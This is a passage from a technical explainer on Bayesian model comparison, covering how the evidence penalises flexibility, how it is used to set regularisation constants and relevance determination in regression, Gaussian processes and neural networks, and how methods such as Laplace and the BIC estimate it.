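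Counting parameters can also understate a model's flexibility. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) fits any data set with a single parameter, whose value can run to tens of thousands of digits. The evidence still penalises this flexibility. If a fit needs 10,000 correct digits and the prior is uniform, only about $10^{-10{,}000}$ of the prior range fits the data, and the Occam factor is equally small.

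The uniform model gives every labelling the same probability, so it seems to assume nothing, but so does a different model that gives every number of crosses the same probability. These are the fair-coin and unknown-bias models again. The fair-coin model spreads its probability evenly over individual sequences of heads and tails, which concentrates it on counts of heads near half, while the unknown-bias model spreads its probability evenly over the counts. Which model looks simpler therefore depends on whether the data are described as sequences or counts. The Bayes factor between them is the same either way, because the number of sequences that give $k$ heads cancels.

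MacKay's sketch also suggests that data sets have a single order from simple to complex. In Murray and Ghahramani's calculation, the two labellings that give all nine points the same label are the most probable under the three-parameter model but among the least probable under the one- and two-parameter models. They tried a second family of models that starts with the offset and then adds $w_1$ and $w_2$. The same few labellings are most probable under all three of its regressions, which is closer to the sketch, but the order of the rest still differs between models. This does not affect model comparison, since computing the evidence does not require ordering the data sets.

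### A vague prior can make sharp predictions

A prior with a standard deviation of 10 is very vague about the weights, but most sets of weights drawn from it produce a sharp boundary with almost no exceptions. A weight of 10, for example, gives a point one unit from the boundary its expected label with probability 0.99995. With a standard deviation of 0.1, every label would have a probability near one half, and all three regressions would behave almost like the uniform model. Narrowing this prior therefore broadens the predictions, whereas in the earlier test of a normal mean, widening the prior broadened them.

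*Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics on The Space of Probability Distributions* (Balasubramanian, 1997) gives a general account of this mismatch. It measures a model's complexity by how many distributions the model contains that could be told apart using data. Neighbouring parameter values may give distributions so alike that even a large sample could hardly distinguish them, but a prior uniform over the parameters counts them separately. In the grid example, weights of 10 and 20 are far apart as numbers but give practically the same predictions.

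In neural networks, a wider prior on the weights can have the opposite effect, making complex functions more likely. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return one yes-or-no output. They drew $10^8$ random settings of the weights, recorded the function each one computed, and measured its complexity by how compressible its list of 128 outputs was. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, each simple function came up often enough to offset the far greater number of complex ones. When the standard deviation was 8, most of the sampled functions were complex. The networks were then trained on half of the 128 inputs. When the true function was simple, those with the wider prior made many more errors on the other half.

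This result depends on the network's activation function, the rule each unit uses to turn its input into an output. With a different activation function, the prior width made hardly any difference. It is therefore hard to predict how a model will spread its probability over data sets from the width of its prior alone.

### Why very large models sometimes pay no penalty

Bayesian statisticians have given conflicting advice about model size. Some compare the evidence at several sizes, while others recommend the largest model that one can compute. Rasmussen and Ghahramani, in *Occam's Razor* (2000), showed that either approach can look right for the same data, depending on the prior. They fitted 24 noisy measurements of a function that jumps from −1 to 1, using a sum of waves:

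$$f(x) = a_0 + \sum_{d=1}^{D} \big(a_d \sin dx + b_d \cos dx\big).$$

The order $D$ is the highest frequency in the sum, and the model has $2D+1$ weights. No finite order reproduces the jump exactly.

In the first version, every frequency has the same prior variance, and the evidence rises with the order, peaks at around 6 and then falls. In the second version, the variance at frequency $d$ is proportional to $1/d^3$. Here the evidence rises until the model is large enough, after which the evidence stays flat and the predictions hardly change. The error bars also look more reasonable than those of the first version at order 6, which confidently predicts a dip in a gap with no measurements.

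Functions drawn from the two priors show why. Rasmussen and Ghahramani held the total variance fixed under both. When all frequencies share it equally, raising the order moves variance from slow waves to fast ones, and at order 500 the functions oscillate wildly. Under the $1/d^3$ rule, the waves beyond order 6 together account for only about 1 per cent of the variance of the waves. The extra weights barely change the data the model predicts, so the evidence hardly penalises them. MacKay's models built from radial basis functions, which are bumps spaced along the axis, also gain parameters without penalty.

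The penalty still applies, however. Rasmussen and Ghahramani next fixed the order at 200, which gives 401 weights for 24 measurements, and varied the exponent in the rule $1/d^\gamma$. In the limit of very many waves, a $\gamma$ below 1 gives discontinuous functions, 2 gives jagged ones like the path of a particle in Brownian motion, and anything above 3 gives smooth ones. The evidence peaked at a $\gamma$ of about 3. All these models had the same number of parameters, so the differences in evidence reflected how complex their functions were.

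These examples are deliberately simple, but they show that the result of comparing model sizes can depend on the prior. A peak at order 6 means that six frequencies are best under a prior that gives every frequency equal variance. The peak is weak evidence that the process behind the data involves six frequencies, because another reasonable prior removes it.

### Measuring flexibility from the fit and the evidence

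Rougier and Priebe define a model's flexibility as the log fit at the posterior's peak minus the log evidence, which does not rely on counting parameters. In their account, a model is flexible if it has many parameters and its prior leaves them free, because the data can then concentrate the posterior in a small part of the prior. A model is stiff if it has few parameters or if its prior constrains them tightly.

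For linear models with Gaussian noise and a normal prior centred on zero, the flexibility falls towards zero as the prior tightens, however many parameters there are. If the prior is fixed and the number of measurements $n$ grows, the flexibility approaches $\tfrac{k}{2}\ln n$ plus a constant, where $k$ is the number of parameters. The first term is the penalty that the BIC uses, so the number of parameters does matter in large samples. But Rougier and Priebe warn against dropping the constant, which depends on the prior and differs between models. At $n = 1{,}000$ the BIC penalty is only about 3.5 per parameter on the log scale, and the constant can easily be large enough to change the ranking.

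Flexibility depends on the data as well as the model, and it differs from the breadth of the curve in MacKay's diagram. The uniform model for the grid has the broadest possible curve, but its flexibility is zero because it has no parameters to adjust. On the second pattern in the table, the one-parameter model has a fit of about 0.12 and evidence of about 0.05, which gives a flexibility of roughly 0.8. The uniform model's evidence there is only 0.002, entirely because it fits badly. A model can therefore have low evidence either because it adapted too much to the data or because it spread its probability over almost all possible data and could not adapt.

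### When parameters outnumber the data

Many modern models, including most neural networks, have more parameters than data points and can fit their training data exactly, yet still predict new data well. As a model grows, its error on new data often falls, rises to a peak when there are about as many parameters as data points, and then falls again. This pattern is known as double descent.

In *Bayesian Double Descent*, Polson and Sokolov (2025) fit polynomials of degree 1 to 50 to 20 noisy measurements of $\sin(5x)$. A straight line is too simple, and degree 5 predicts well. The degree 20 curve passes through every point but swings wildly between them. The degree 50 curve also passes through every point, yet predicts better than the degree 20 curve.

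When there are more coefficients than data points, infinitely many polynomials fit the data perfectly. Polson and Sokolov's fitting method picks the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. A normal prior centred on zero leads to the same choice as the assumed noise approaches zero, so the method inherently favours small coefficients. Polson and Sokolov argue that the prior on each model's parameters causes the error to fall a second time.

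They see no conflict between double descent and the evidence penalty. The evidence measures how well a model predicted the data before it was fitted, whereas double descent concerns how well it predicts new data after fitting. A large model with a suitable prior may predict new data well and still have lower evidence than a smaller one. Their example gives only modest support for very large models, because they compare degree 50 with the peak at degree 20 and still describe degree 5 as the "classical optimum". They also warn that the BIC approximates the evidence poorly when parameters outnumber data points.

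The evidence does not always favour models with fewer dimensions, although Polson and Sokolov write that it does. Rasmussen and Ghahramani's flat curve is one counterexample, and *Monotonicity and Double Descent in Uncertainty Estimation with Gaussian Processes* (Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2022) gives a stronger one. Gaussian processes place a prior directly on functions, and linear regression with normal priors is a special case. Hodgkinson and colleagues proved that, for large data sets and under certain conditions, the evidence rises steadily with the number of input variables if the scale of the prior is retuned each time to maximise the evidence. When they fixed the scale in their experiments, the evidence got worse at high dimensions.

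One test started with 30 variables from a set of medical scans and added columns of random numbers. The evidence improved, even though random numbers contain no information about the outcome. Adding copies of existing columns or columns of zeros did not improve it. A likely explanation is that the model assumed less noise than the data contain, which is what the theorem requires for linear regression. A sum over many unrelated columns varies almost independently from one data point to the next, so it can act as the missing noise. The rise in evidence would then indicate a wrong noise level and give no reason to believe that the new columns matter.

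*The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models* (2023) suggests that for any class of models with more parameters than data, there may be priors under which the evidence increases with dimension. Its example is linear regression where each weight has a prior variance of one divided by the number of weights, which keeps the total prior variance constant as the model grows.

### Simulating data from the prior

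The practical way to check whether extra parameters make a model more flexible is to compare data sets simulated from the smaller and larger models. For each model, you draw a parameter setting from the prior, simulate a data set of the same size and layout as the real one, and repeat this a few hundred times. This doesn't use the observed outcomes and is usually much easier than computing the evidence.

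The first thing to compare is the spread of the simulated data. *To select or not to select* (Riha, Lindgren and colleagues, 2026) shows a problem with a common default. If each input has variance 1 and each weight has an independent normal prior with variance 1, the variance of their weighted sum equals the number of inputs. Its standard deviation is therefore 1 with one input and 10 with a hundred. In a logistic regression whose inputs all lie one standard deviation from their means, prior draws almost never give a probability below 0.01 or above 0.99 with one input, but about 65 per cent do with a hundred. Each prior looks reasonable on its own, so a modeller can make the larger model this confident without intending to.

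Each added input changes the predictions very little, so comparing a model with the next one up can miss the problem, and comparing the smallest candidate with the largest is better. Riha and colleagues recommend "predictively consistent" priors, under which the variance of the weighted sum stays bounded and approaches a limit as the model grows. One way to do this is to fix the total variance and divide it among the weights. In their simulations, large models with such priors usually predicted new data at least as well as smaller models picked by a selection method. They suggest that when a smaller model does predict better, the larger model's prior may be the reason.

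It helps to plot some of the simulated curves as well as checking their variance, and to ask whether someone who knows the subject would find them believable. The total variance can stay fixed while the functions become wilder, as happened with Rasmussen and Ghahramani's first prior. If the larger model's simulated data look much like the smaller model's, its extra parameters should lower its evidence only slightly. If the larger model's data include many results that nobody would expect, the prior needs fixing before the evidence can be used to judge the extra parameters.

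## Using the evidence to set the strength of regularisation

People who fit flexible models to noisy data usually regularise them by adding a penalty on large parameter values to the error they minimise. The regularising constant, $\alpha$, sets the strength of the penalty. They usually choose it by cross-validation, in which they fit the model with several values of $\alpha$ and keep the one that best predicts data left out of the fit. Values of $\alpha$ can also be ranked by their evidence, which doesn't require leaving any data out. The common claim that the Bayesian approach needs no explicit regularisation term is only partly true.

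### The prior is the penalty

Suppose a model predicts $y(x) = \sum_h w_h \phi_h(x)$, a weighted sum of $k$ fixed basis functions such as powers of $x$ or bumps spaced along the axis. There are $N$ measurements $t_m$, each with normal noise of variance $1/\beta$. The likelihood is then proportional to $e^{-\beta E_D}$, where $E_D$ is half the sum of squared errors. Give each weight an independent normal prior with mean zero and variance $1/\alpha$. The prior is proportional to $e^{-\alpha E_W}$, where $E_W$ is half the sum of squared weights:

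$$E_D = \tfrac12\sum_{m=1}^{N}\big(y(x_m)-t_m\big)^2, \qquad E_W = \tfrac12\sum_{h=1}^{k} w_h^2.$$

The posterior is proportional to the product of the two, $e^{-(\beta E_D + \alpha E_W)}$. It peaks at the weights that minimise

$$M = \beta E_D + \alpha E_W,$$

which is the error plus a penalty on squared weights. Statisticians call this ridge regression, and people who train neural networks call it weight decay. Anyone who uses it finds the peak of a posterior under a normal prior, whether or not they think of it that way. The fitted weights depend only on the ratio $\alpha/\beta$. Other penalties correspond to other priors. For example, penalising the integral of the squared second derivative of $y(x)$ gives cubic splines, a standard method for drawing smooth curves, and amounts to a prior belief that the curve is smooth.

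In the earlier test of a normal mean, the measured average was 0.2. A prior with standard deviation 1 moves the fitted mean only to 0.198, while one with standard deviation 0.1 moves it to 0.1.

The Bayesian approach therefore keeps the penalty, in the form of the prior. With $\alpha = 0$ the posterior peak would be the unregularised best fit, which in a flexible model follows the noise. The approach removes the need to set $\alpha$ by hand or by cross-validation. It also needs no extra penalty per parameter, such as the one in the BIC, because the Occam factor already accounts for the parameters. *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (2025) describes how one training run replaces a separate run for each candidate value, and how all the labelled data can go into training.

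In deep learning, "no explicit regularisation" often has another meaning. *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (2025) notes that large networks generalise well with little or no penalty in their training objective, and attributes this to the architecture and the optimiser. Stopping training early has a similar effect. MacKay points out that gradient descent from small initial weights passes through much the same solutions as fits with a gradually weaker penalty, so stopping early resembles using a strong penalty. Both claims concern training without a penalty, whereas the evidence is used to set the constant in a penalty that is still there.

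### The evidence for each value of α

Each value of $\alpha$ gives a different prior and therefore a different model in the sense used so far, so choosing $\alpha$ is model comparison over a continuous range. A larger $\alpha$ gives a narrower prior and a less flexible model.

For this linear model the Gaussian formula for the evidence is exact. Writing $E_D^*$ and $E_W^*$ for the two sums at the posterior's peak, the log evidence is

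$$\ln P(D\mid\alpha,\beta) = -\beta E_D^* - \alpha E_W^* - \tfrac12\ln\det A + \tfrac{k}{2}\ln\alpha + \tfrac{N}{2}\ln\frac{\beta}{2\pi}.$$

The matrix $A$ again contains the second derivatives of minus the log posterior. The first and last terms are the log of the fit, and the other three are the log of the Occam factor. As $\alpha$ falls, the fit improves, but the term $\tfrac{k}{2}\ln\alpha$ falls because the prior covers a larger volume. The evidence therefore peaks at an intermediate value of $\alpha$.

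To find the peak, we differentiate with respect to $\alpha$ and set the result to zero. The fitted weights move when $\alpha$ changes, but they minimise $M$, so this movement has no first-order effect on $M$, and its derivative is just $E_W^*$. The eigenvalues of $A$ are $\lambda_a + \alpha$, one for each of $k$ directions in the space of weights, where $\lambda_a$ comes from the data and $\alpha$ from the prior. The derivative of $\ln\det A$ is therefore the sum of $1/(\lambda_a+\alpha)$, and the condition is

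$$-E_W^* - \tfrac12\sum_{a=1}^{k}\frac{1}{\lambda_a+\alpha} + \frac{k}{2\alpha} = 0.$$

Multiplying by $2\alpha$ and rearranging gives

$$2\alpha E_W^* = \gamma, \qquad \gamma = \sum_{a=1}^{k}\frac{\lambda_a}{\lambda_a+\alpha}.$$

The effective number of parameters, $\gamma$, is how many parameters are determined by the data rather than by the prior. MacKay calls it the number of good parameter measurements.

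### The effective number of parameters

Each $\lambda_a$ measures how precisely the data alone fix the weights in one direction. If $\lambda_a$ is much larger than $\alpha$, the data dominate and that direction adds nearly 1 to $\gamma$. If it is much smaller, the prior dominates and the direction adds nearly 0. The table gives these contributions for a model with four parameters.

| Precision from the data, $\lambda$ | Contribution at $\alpha = 0.01$ | At $\alpha = 1$ | At $\alpha = 10$ |
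|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| **Effective number, $\gamma$** | **3.49** | **2.41** | **1.50** |

At $\alpha = 1$ the data determine about 2.4 of the four parameters. Each weight's contribution to this total is its fitted value divided by its unregularised value. The second weight keeps 91 per cent of its unregularised value at $\alpha = 1$ but only half at $\alpha = 10$.

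The condition for the best $\alpha$ can be rewritten as

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} = \frac{\sum_h w_h^2}{\gamma},$$

so the prior variance should equal the sum of the squared fitted weights divided by $\gamma$. Dividing by $k$ would seem more natural. But weights that the data hardly determine are close to zero only because the prior holds them there, and counting them would make the variance look too small.

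The matching condition for the noise level is $2\beta E_D^* = N - \gamma$. It extends the rule of dividing by $N-1$ when estimating a variance around a fitted mean. Here $\gamma$ replaces the 1 because a regularised model fits about $\gamma$ units of noise, compared with one unit for a fitted mean.

The condition for $\alpha$ also leads to a simple procedure:

1. Choose a starting value of $\alpha$ and find the weights that minimise $M$.
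2. Compute $\gamma$ from the eigenvalues, and $E_W$ from the fitted weights.
3. Replace $\alpha$ by $\gamma/(2E_W)$, refit, and repeat until $\alpha$ stops changing.

The normal-mean example has one parameter, with $\lambda = 100$. Starting from $\alpha = 1$, the procedure updates $\alpha$ to 25.3, 31.3 and 32.8, and it settles at 33.3. This value corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 0.17 and shrinks the fitted mean from 0.2 to 0.15. The effective number of parameters is 0.75.

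MacKay says he was at first unhappy with this method because it seems to choose the prior after seeing the data. He answers that the real prior is a mixture over all values of $\alpha$, flat in $\ln\alpha$. Proper inference averages over these values, weighting each by its posterior probability. Using only the best value is a good approximation if the evidence has one strong peak and the predictions change little across it. He gives the approximate uncertainty in $\ln\alpha$ as $\sqrt{2/\gamma}$. With 50 well-determined parameters this is 0.2, so $\alpha$ is known to within about 20 per cent. With only one or two such parameters, a single best value can be a poor summary.

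### MacKay's interpolation study

MacKay tested the method on two small sets of noisy points sampled from curves. Data set X has 37 unevenly spaced points from a curve with sharp corners, and data set Y comes from a much smoother curve. He fixed the noise level at its true value, so the tests concerned only $\alpha$ and the choice of basis functions.

He first fitted X with 60 bump-shaped basis functions, more than there were data points. At $\alpha = 6000$ the curve was too flat to follow the data, and at a very small $\alpha$ it oscillated, fitting the noise. The evidence peaked at $\alpha = 2.5$, with a one-standard-deviation interval from 1.3 to 5.0. He also looked for the $\alpha$ with the lowest error on each of two test sets, both more than twice the size of X. The two values lay on either side of 2.5 and differed by more than the width of the evidence's interval. On this problem,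 test data were a noisier guide to $\alpha$ than the evidence, even though they required many more measurements.

He then compared models of different sizes, choosing $\alpha$ afresh for each. With Legendre polynomials, a standard set of polynomial basis functions, the evidence rose steeply with the degree and then fell slowly. The slopes differ because a model that is too simple misfits every data point, so its log evidence drops in proportion to $N$, whereas the log Occam factor for surplus coefficients grows only like $k\ln N$. On X the best polynomial had 38 coefficients, close to the number of points, because polynomials describe a curve with corners poorly. On Y the best had 11, so the method does not always match the number of coefficients to the number of points.

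For the bump-shaped functions, the evidence levelled off once there were enough bumps, because adding more of the same width does not let the curve change any faster. The width does matter, and MacKay set it to its most probable value, then multiplied the evidence by an Occam factor to account for having fitted the width.

A third family, splines, uses sums of waves like those in Rasmussen and Ghahramani's example, with a prior variance proportional to $1/\text{frequency}^p$. Adding more waves lowered the evidence when $p$ was 0 or 1, but not when $p$ was 3 or more.

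The table gives the highest log evidence for each kind of model. Only differences within a column have meaning, and a difference of 1 corresponds to a Bayes factor of $e$, about 2.7.

| Model | Data set X (sharp corners) | Data set Y (smooth) |
|---|---|---|
| Legendre polynomials | −47 (38 coefficients) | 23.8 (11 coefficients) |
| Gaussian bumps | −28.8 | 27.1 |
| Cauchy bumps, which have longer tails | −18.9 | 25.7 |
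| Splines | −5.6 ($p = 3$) | 22.1 ($p = 4$) |
| Hermite functions | −66 (18 coefficients) | 42.2 (3 coefficients) |
| Neural networks | −12.6 (25 parameters) | 25.7 (19 parameters) |

On X, the best spline leads the best neural network by 7.0 in natural log evidence, a Bayes factor of about 1,100. Hermite functions, which are polynomials multiplied by a bell curve, come last on X but first on Y, where they lead the Gaussian bumps by 15.1, a Bayes factor of more than three million. MacKay generated Y from a Hermite function with three coefficients. The evidence was therefore highest for the right family and the right number of coefficients, even though several of the other models can also fit a smooth curve through the points.

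This success depended on including the true model among the candidates. MacKay shows that a true model has higher log evidence than any other fixed model, when averaged over the data sets the true model would generate. If all the candidates are poor, however, even the best $\alpha$ under a bad prior may predict badly. He treats such failures as useful, and gives the sharpening of blurred images as an example. Researchers in that field had long set $\alpha$ by other criteria, and when they first set it with the evidence, the disappointing results revealed that the prior was wrong and led to better priors.

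### Separate constants for separate inputs

A single $\alpha$ regularises all weights equally, which is a poor assumption for a neural network whose layers play different roles. MacKay's *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* reports that using one decay rate for all the weights made the evidence a much worse guide to test error. The theory extends directly to several values of $\alpha$, each with its own $\gamma$.

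Automatic relevance determination goes further and gives each input its own regularisation constant, $\alpha$. If an input has nothing to do with the outcome, its $\alpha$ should grow until its weights are practically zero. *Sparsity by Default* (Cai, 2026), a survey of the method, reports that MacKay used the method in a 1993 competition to predict energy use and won by a substantial margin against a field of roughly 150.

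The method is now most common in Gaussian processes, where the constants are length-scales, one for each input. A length-scale is the distance over which the function stays similar as that input changes, so a very long one means that the input hardly matters. With normal noise, the log evidence has an exact formula,

$$\ln P(D\mid\ell) = -\tfrac12\,\mathbf{y}^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{y} - \tfrac12\ln\det K - \tfrac{N}{2}\ln 2\pi,$$

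where $\mathbf{y}$ holds the measured outcomes and $K$ is the covariance that the prior and the noise together imply for them. The first term measures fit and the second penalises flexibility. Shortening a length-scale usually improves the first and worsens the second.

Cai demonstrates this on 120 simulated measurements that depend on the first of two inputs but not the second. Maximising the evidence gave length-scales of about 1.7 and 140, so the fitted surface was nearly flat along the irrelevant input. The method ranks inputs but never removes one completely, so users must choose a cutoff. One way to choose it is to add an artificial input known to be irrelevant and see where it ranks. The ranking can also mislead, because a length-scale measures how fast the function varies, not how much the input contributes to predictions. A small but wavy effect can rank above a large linear one.

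In *Joint Model and Data Sparsification via the Marginal Likelihood*, Timans, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2026) give every weight its own $\alpha$ and every data point its own noise variance, so that the fit can discount outliers. On a standard data set of 128 measurements from motorcycle crash tests, with a polynomial of 12 features, this lowered the cross-validated prediction error from 24.6 to 23.6. It also picked out noisy points that the ordinary method treats like all the others. One of the algorithms they use is MacKay's updating rule, which usually converges faster than the main alternative, expectation maximisation, but doesn't guarantee that each step improves the evidence.

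### Tuning neural networks

The evidence integral has no exact formula for neural networks, and for decades few people used the evidence to tune large ones. Immer, Bauer and colleagues revived MacKay's approach in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021), using approximations to the matrix $A$ that are faster to compute. Their method alternates ordinary training with updates to the regularising constants, one per layer, and uses no validation data. It relies on a Gaussian approximation around one peak of the posterior, which can be very inaccurate for a network.

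The method matched or beat cross-validated alternatives on six of eight small regression problems. On one of the other two, a set of measurements of yacht hulls, two of its three approximations did much worse. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, a convolutional network reached 80.5 per cent accuracy with the method, compared with 77.4 per cent when cross-validation set the constant. A residual network, a deeper design, improved from 83.7 to 86.1 per cent, though its baseline used settings from earlier work rather than a fresh search. Training took about twice as long as a single run with fixed constants. The method adjusted up to about 400 constants in that time, in which cross-validation could have tried only two settings.

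*Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* calls the approach "underutilized" for large models, although it has been well known for decades. One obstacle is that many researchers replace the evidence with a lower bound that is easier to compute. The paper shows that maximising the usual bound leads to regularisation constants that make the model underfit the data, and it proposes giving the likelihood more weight in the bound. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) suggests that the idea may be more widely used than it seems. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained from different starting points. The paper argues that this common practice implicitly learns a prior by maximising the evidence.

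### How maximising the evidence can overfit

The evidence penalises flexibility in the weights because it averages over them. Picking the best value of $\alpha$ involves no such averaging, so that choice carries no penalty. In the normal-mean example, a prior standard deviation of 1 gave a Bayes factor of 1.39 in favour of the zero-mean model. With the tuned standard deviation of 0.17, the Bayes factor is 2.2 in favour of the free-mean model. The tuned free-mean model can never have lower evidence than the zero-mean model, because shrinking its prior to zero width turns it into the zero-mean model. The best fit was useless for comparing nested models for the same reason, except that the parameters were tuned there instead of the prior.

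The effect is small when many weights share one constant, but it grows when each weight has its own. Suppose a linear model has 100 inputs, none of which affects the outcome, and their estimated weights are independent of one another. If an estimate is $z$ standard errors from zero, the condition $2\alpha E_W = \gamma$ implies that the fitted weight is $1 - 1/z^2$ times the estimate when $z$ is above 1, and zero otherwise. For example, an estimate two standard errors from zero keeps three quarters of its value. By chance, about 32 of the 100 estimates will be more than one standard error from zero, so about 32 irrelevant inputs stay in the model.

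A single shared constant does far better here because it is set from 100 estimates instead of one. The fraction kept then depends on the average of $z^2$ over all 100 weights, which is close to 1. Even if that average is 1.14, one standard deviation too high, each weight keeps only 12 per cent of its value. MacKay's formula also implies that a constant for a single weight is poorly determined, since its $\gamma$ is at most 1 and $\alpha$ is therefore uncertain by a factor of at least 4 in either direction.

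Qi, Minka and colleagues, in *Predictive Automatic Relevance Determination by Expectation Propagation*, showed that this kind of overfitting occurs in classification problems with many irrelevant features. They proposed choosing the constants by estimated predictive performance instead. Cai illustrates a related problem with three relevant inputs among a growing number of irrelevant ones. With 40 inputs and 150 measurements, the two strongest relevant inputs still stood out clearly, but the weakest was almost indistinguishable from the irrelevant ones.

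The extreme case is a hypothesis that Jaynes called the "Sure Thing", which predicts exactly the data that occurred and so has enormous evidence. MacKay answers that it belongs to an immense class of similar hypotheses, one for each possible data set, so each must have a tiny prior probability. Maximising the evidence alone ignores those prior probabilities, so a flexible enough search over priors can come close to the Sure Thing by finding a prior concentrated on one overfitted solution. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* demonstrates this with a Gaussian process whose average curve comes from a small neural network. The penalty term in the evidence depends only on the covariance, so nothing penalises the network for overfitting. Maximising the evidence produced a curve that overfitted the training points and made confident, wrong predictions beyond them.

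Putting the network inside the covariance, where the penalty applies, does not necessarily help. In deep kernel learning, a neural network transforms the inputs before a Gaussian process uses them, and people commonly train all the network's weights by maximising the evidence. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) reports a test of this method on 200 points from a smooth curve, using a network with more than 5,000 weights. The fit was jagged, and it was far off outside the range of the data. An ordinary Gaussian process with a few constants gave a smooth fit. An ordinary network of the same design, trained to minimise squared error, also overfitted, but less than the deep kernel model.

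Ober and colleagues explain the result by the scale of the covariance. If that scale is free, the fit term in the log evidence always equals $-N/2$ at the optimum. They infer that further gains come mainly from lowering the penalty, which a flexible network can do by making all the data points highly correlated. Wilson, Hu and colleagues, who include the inventors of deep kernel learning, dispute this in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025). They argue that the best scale depends on the data and on all the other constants, so substituting it back into the formula brings in a new term that measures fit. They add that if the original argument held, ordinary Gaussian processes would learn huge length-scales and fit nearly straight lines, which they do not.

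The algebra in the reply is right, and it shows that the penalty does not act alone, but it does not explain away the jagged fit. An ordinary Gaussian process cannot correlate all the points without spoiling its fit, but Ober and colleagues' argument was about networks flexible enough to correlate all the points and still fit them well. Wilson and colleagues accept that the evidence can fail to match performance on new data. They recommend care in training, for example by first training the network in the ordinary way and then fine-tuning it with the evidence.

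Maximising the evidence can also cause underfitting. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* describes a case where the weights that generalise best are large, but most other large weights fit very badly and some smaller ones fit moderately well. A prior wide enough to include the best weights also includes the bad ones, which lower its average fit. The evidence therefore peaks at a narrower prior, making $\alpha$ too large. More data removes this bias, because the likelihood of the best weights eventually dominates the average.

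### Averaging over the constants

The remedy for overfitting is to give the constants a prior and average over them, as with any other unknown. Suppose someone testing the normal mean is unsure whether the prior standard deviation should be 0.1, 1 or 10, and gives each a probability of one third. The free-mean model's evidence is then the average of its three values, which is 0.9 times that of the zero-mean model. Picking the best of the three would have given a ratio of 1.9. The average is lower because it includes the settings that predicted the data badly, and this restores the penalty that is lost by picking the best setting.

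When there are many constants, the usual method is to draw samples from their posterior and average the predictions. Radford Neal applied this to relevance determination in neural networks in the 1990s. Ober and colleagues found that a fully Bayesian treatment of deep kernel learning removed the overfitting and outperformed both ordinary networks and ordinary Gaussian processes. *Sparse Gaussian Process Hyperparameters* (2022) also finds that averaging has practical benefits in Gaussian processes, and develops a way to do it that requires less computation.

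The main drawback is the computation required. Cai estimates that sampling takes hundreds or thousands of model evaluations, while maximising the evidence takes a few optimisation runs. He recommends maximising when there are up to about twenty inputs and a few thousand data points, with several restarts because the search can stop at a poor local peak. With many more inputs and few data, he recommends averaging, under a prior under which most inputs are likely to be irrelevant. The answer then depends on that prior, much as it depended on $\tau$ in the normal-mean test.

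## Estimating the evidence when the integral has no closed form

The coin, the normal mean and linear regression have exact formulas for the evidence, but most models scientists use do not. Adding up the likelihood on a grid works for one or two parameters. With ten parameters and 20 values for each, the grid has about ten trillion points. If the data narrow each parameter to a tenth of its prior range, the likelihood is appreciable in only one ten-billionth of the combined prior range, so almost all of the points add almost nothing to the sum.

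A model can be fitted without computing this integral. The usual method is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms that draw samples from the posterior using only ratios of posterior densities. The evidence cancels in these ratios, so the samples do not directly give its value.

Two studies compared many ways of estimating the evidence. Fourment, Magee and colleagues (2018), in *19 dubious ways to compute the marginal likelihood of a phylogenetic tree*, tested 19 methods on evolutionary trees from five real data sets, using very long MCMC runs as the reference. Nelson, Ford and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying the Bayesian Evidence for a Planet in Radial Velocity Data*, gave astronomers six simulated records of a star's changing velocity and asked them to estimate the evidence for zero, one, two and three planets, all using the same likelihood and priors.

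### The Laplace approximation and the BIC

The Laplace approximation applies MacKay's Gaussian formula to a posterior that is only roughly Gaussian. You find the posterior's peak, compute the second derivatives there, and insert both into the formula. For one two-planet problem in the astronomers' test, the approximation took 319 likelihood evaluations, compared with 8.8 million for one sampling method. Both results were close to the median. This version of the approximation used a simplified description of the orbits, which Nelson and colleagues consider unsuitable for very elongated orbits.

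The Laplace approximation fails when the posterior is strongly skewed, has several peaks, or peaks at the edge of the allowed range. Peaks at the edge are common in evolutionary trees, where the most probable length of a branch can be zero. Fourment and colleagues therefore fitted a gamma distribution, which can peak at zero, to each branch length instead of a normal distribution. This method was among the fastest and gave good results, although its accuracy varied between data sets.

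The BIC, or Bayesian information criterion, is cruder. Gideon Schwarz introduced it in 1978. It keeps only the best fit and the part of the penalty that grows with the number of measurements $n$:

$$\ln P(D \mid M) \approx \ln L_{\max} - \frac{k}{2}\ln n,$$

where $k$ is the number of free parameters. (Software usually reports $-2$ times this quantity, so lower values are better.) In the normal-mean test, with $n = 100$ and an estimate two standard errors from zero, freeing the mean raises the log likelihood by 2 and costs $\tfrac12 \ln 100 = 2.30$. The difference of 0.30 is a Bayes factor of 1.35 for the zero-mean model. The exact value is 1.39 when the prior standard deviation $\tau$ is 1.

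The agreement depends on that choice of $\tau$. The BIC does not include $\tau$, so it gives the same 1.35 for the earlier priors with $\tau = 0.1$ and $\tau = 10$, where the exact answers are very different.

Comparing the BIC with the exact Bayes factor reveals its implicit prior. When $n$ is large, the exact Bayes factor in favour of a zero mean approaches $(\tau/\sigma)\sqrt{n}\,e^{-z^2/2}$, while the BIC gives $\sqrt{n}\,e^{-z^2/2}$. The two match if $\tau = \sigma$, meaning the prior for the mean is as wide as the noise in a single measurement. Statisticians call this a unit-information prior because it contains about as much information as one data point. It is a moderate choice, but it ties the expected size of an effect to the precision of the instrument. Halving the noise would halve the range of effects that this prior makes plausible, even though the effect itself has not changed.

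The value of $n$ can also be unclear. Ten readings from each of ten patients make 100 measurements, but they may contain little more information about the average patient than one reading from each would. In the planet test, the BIC generally favoured the same model as the other methods but sometimes gave much more extreme odds.

### The Savage-Dickey ratio for nested models

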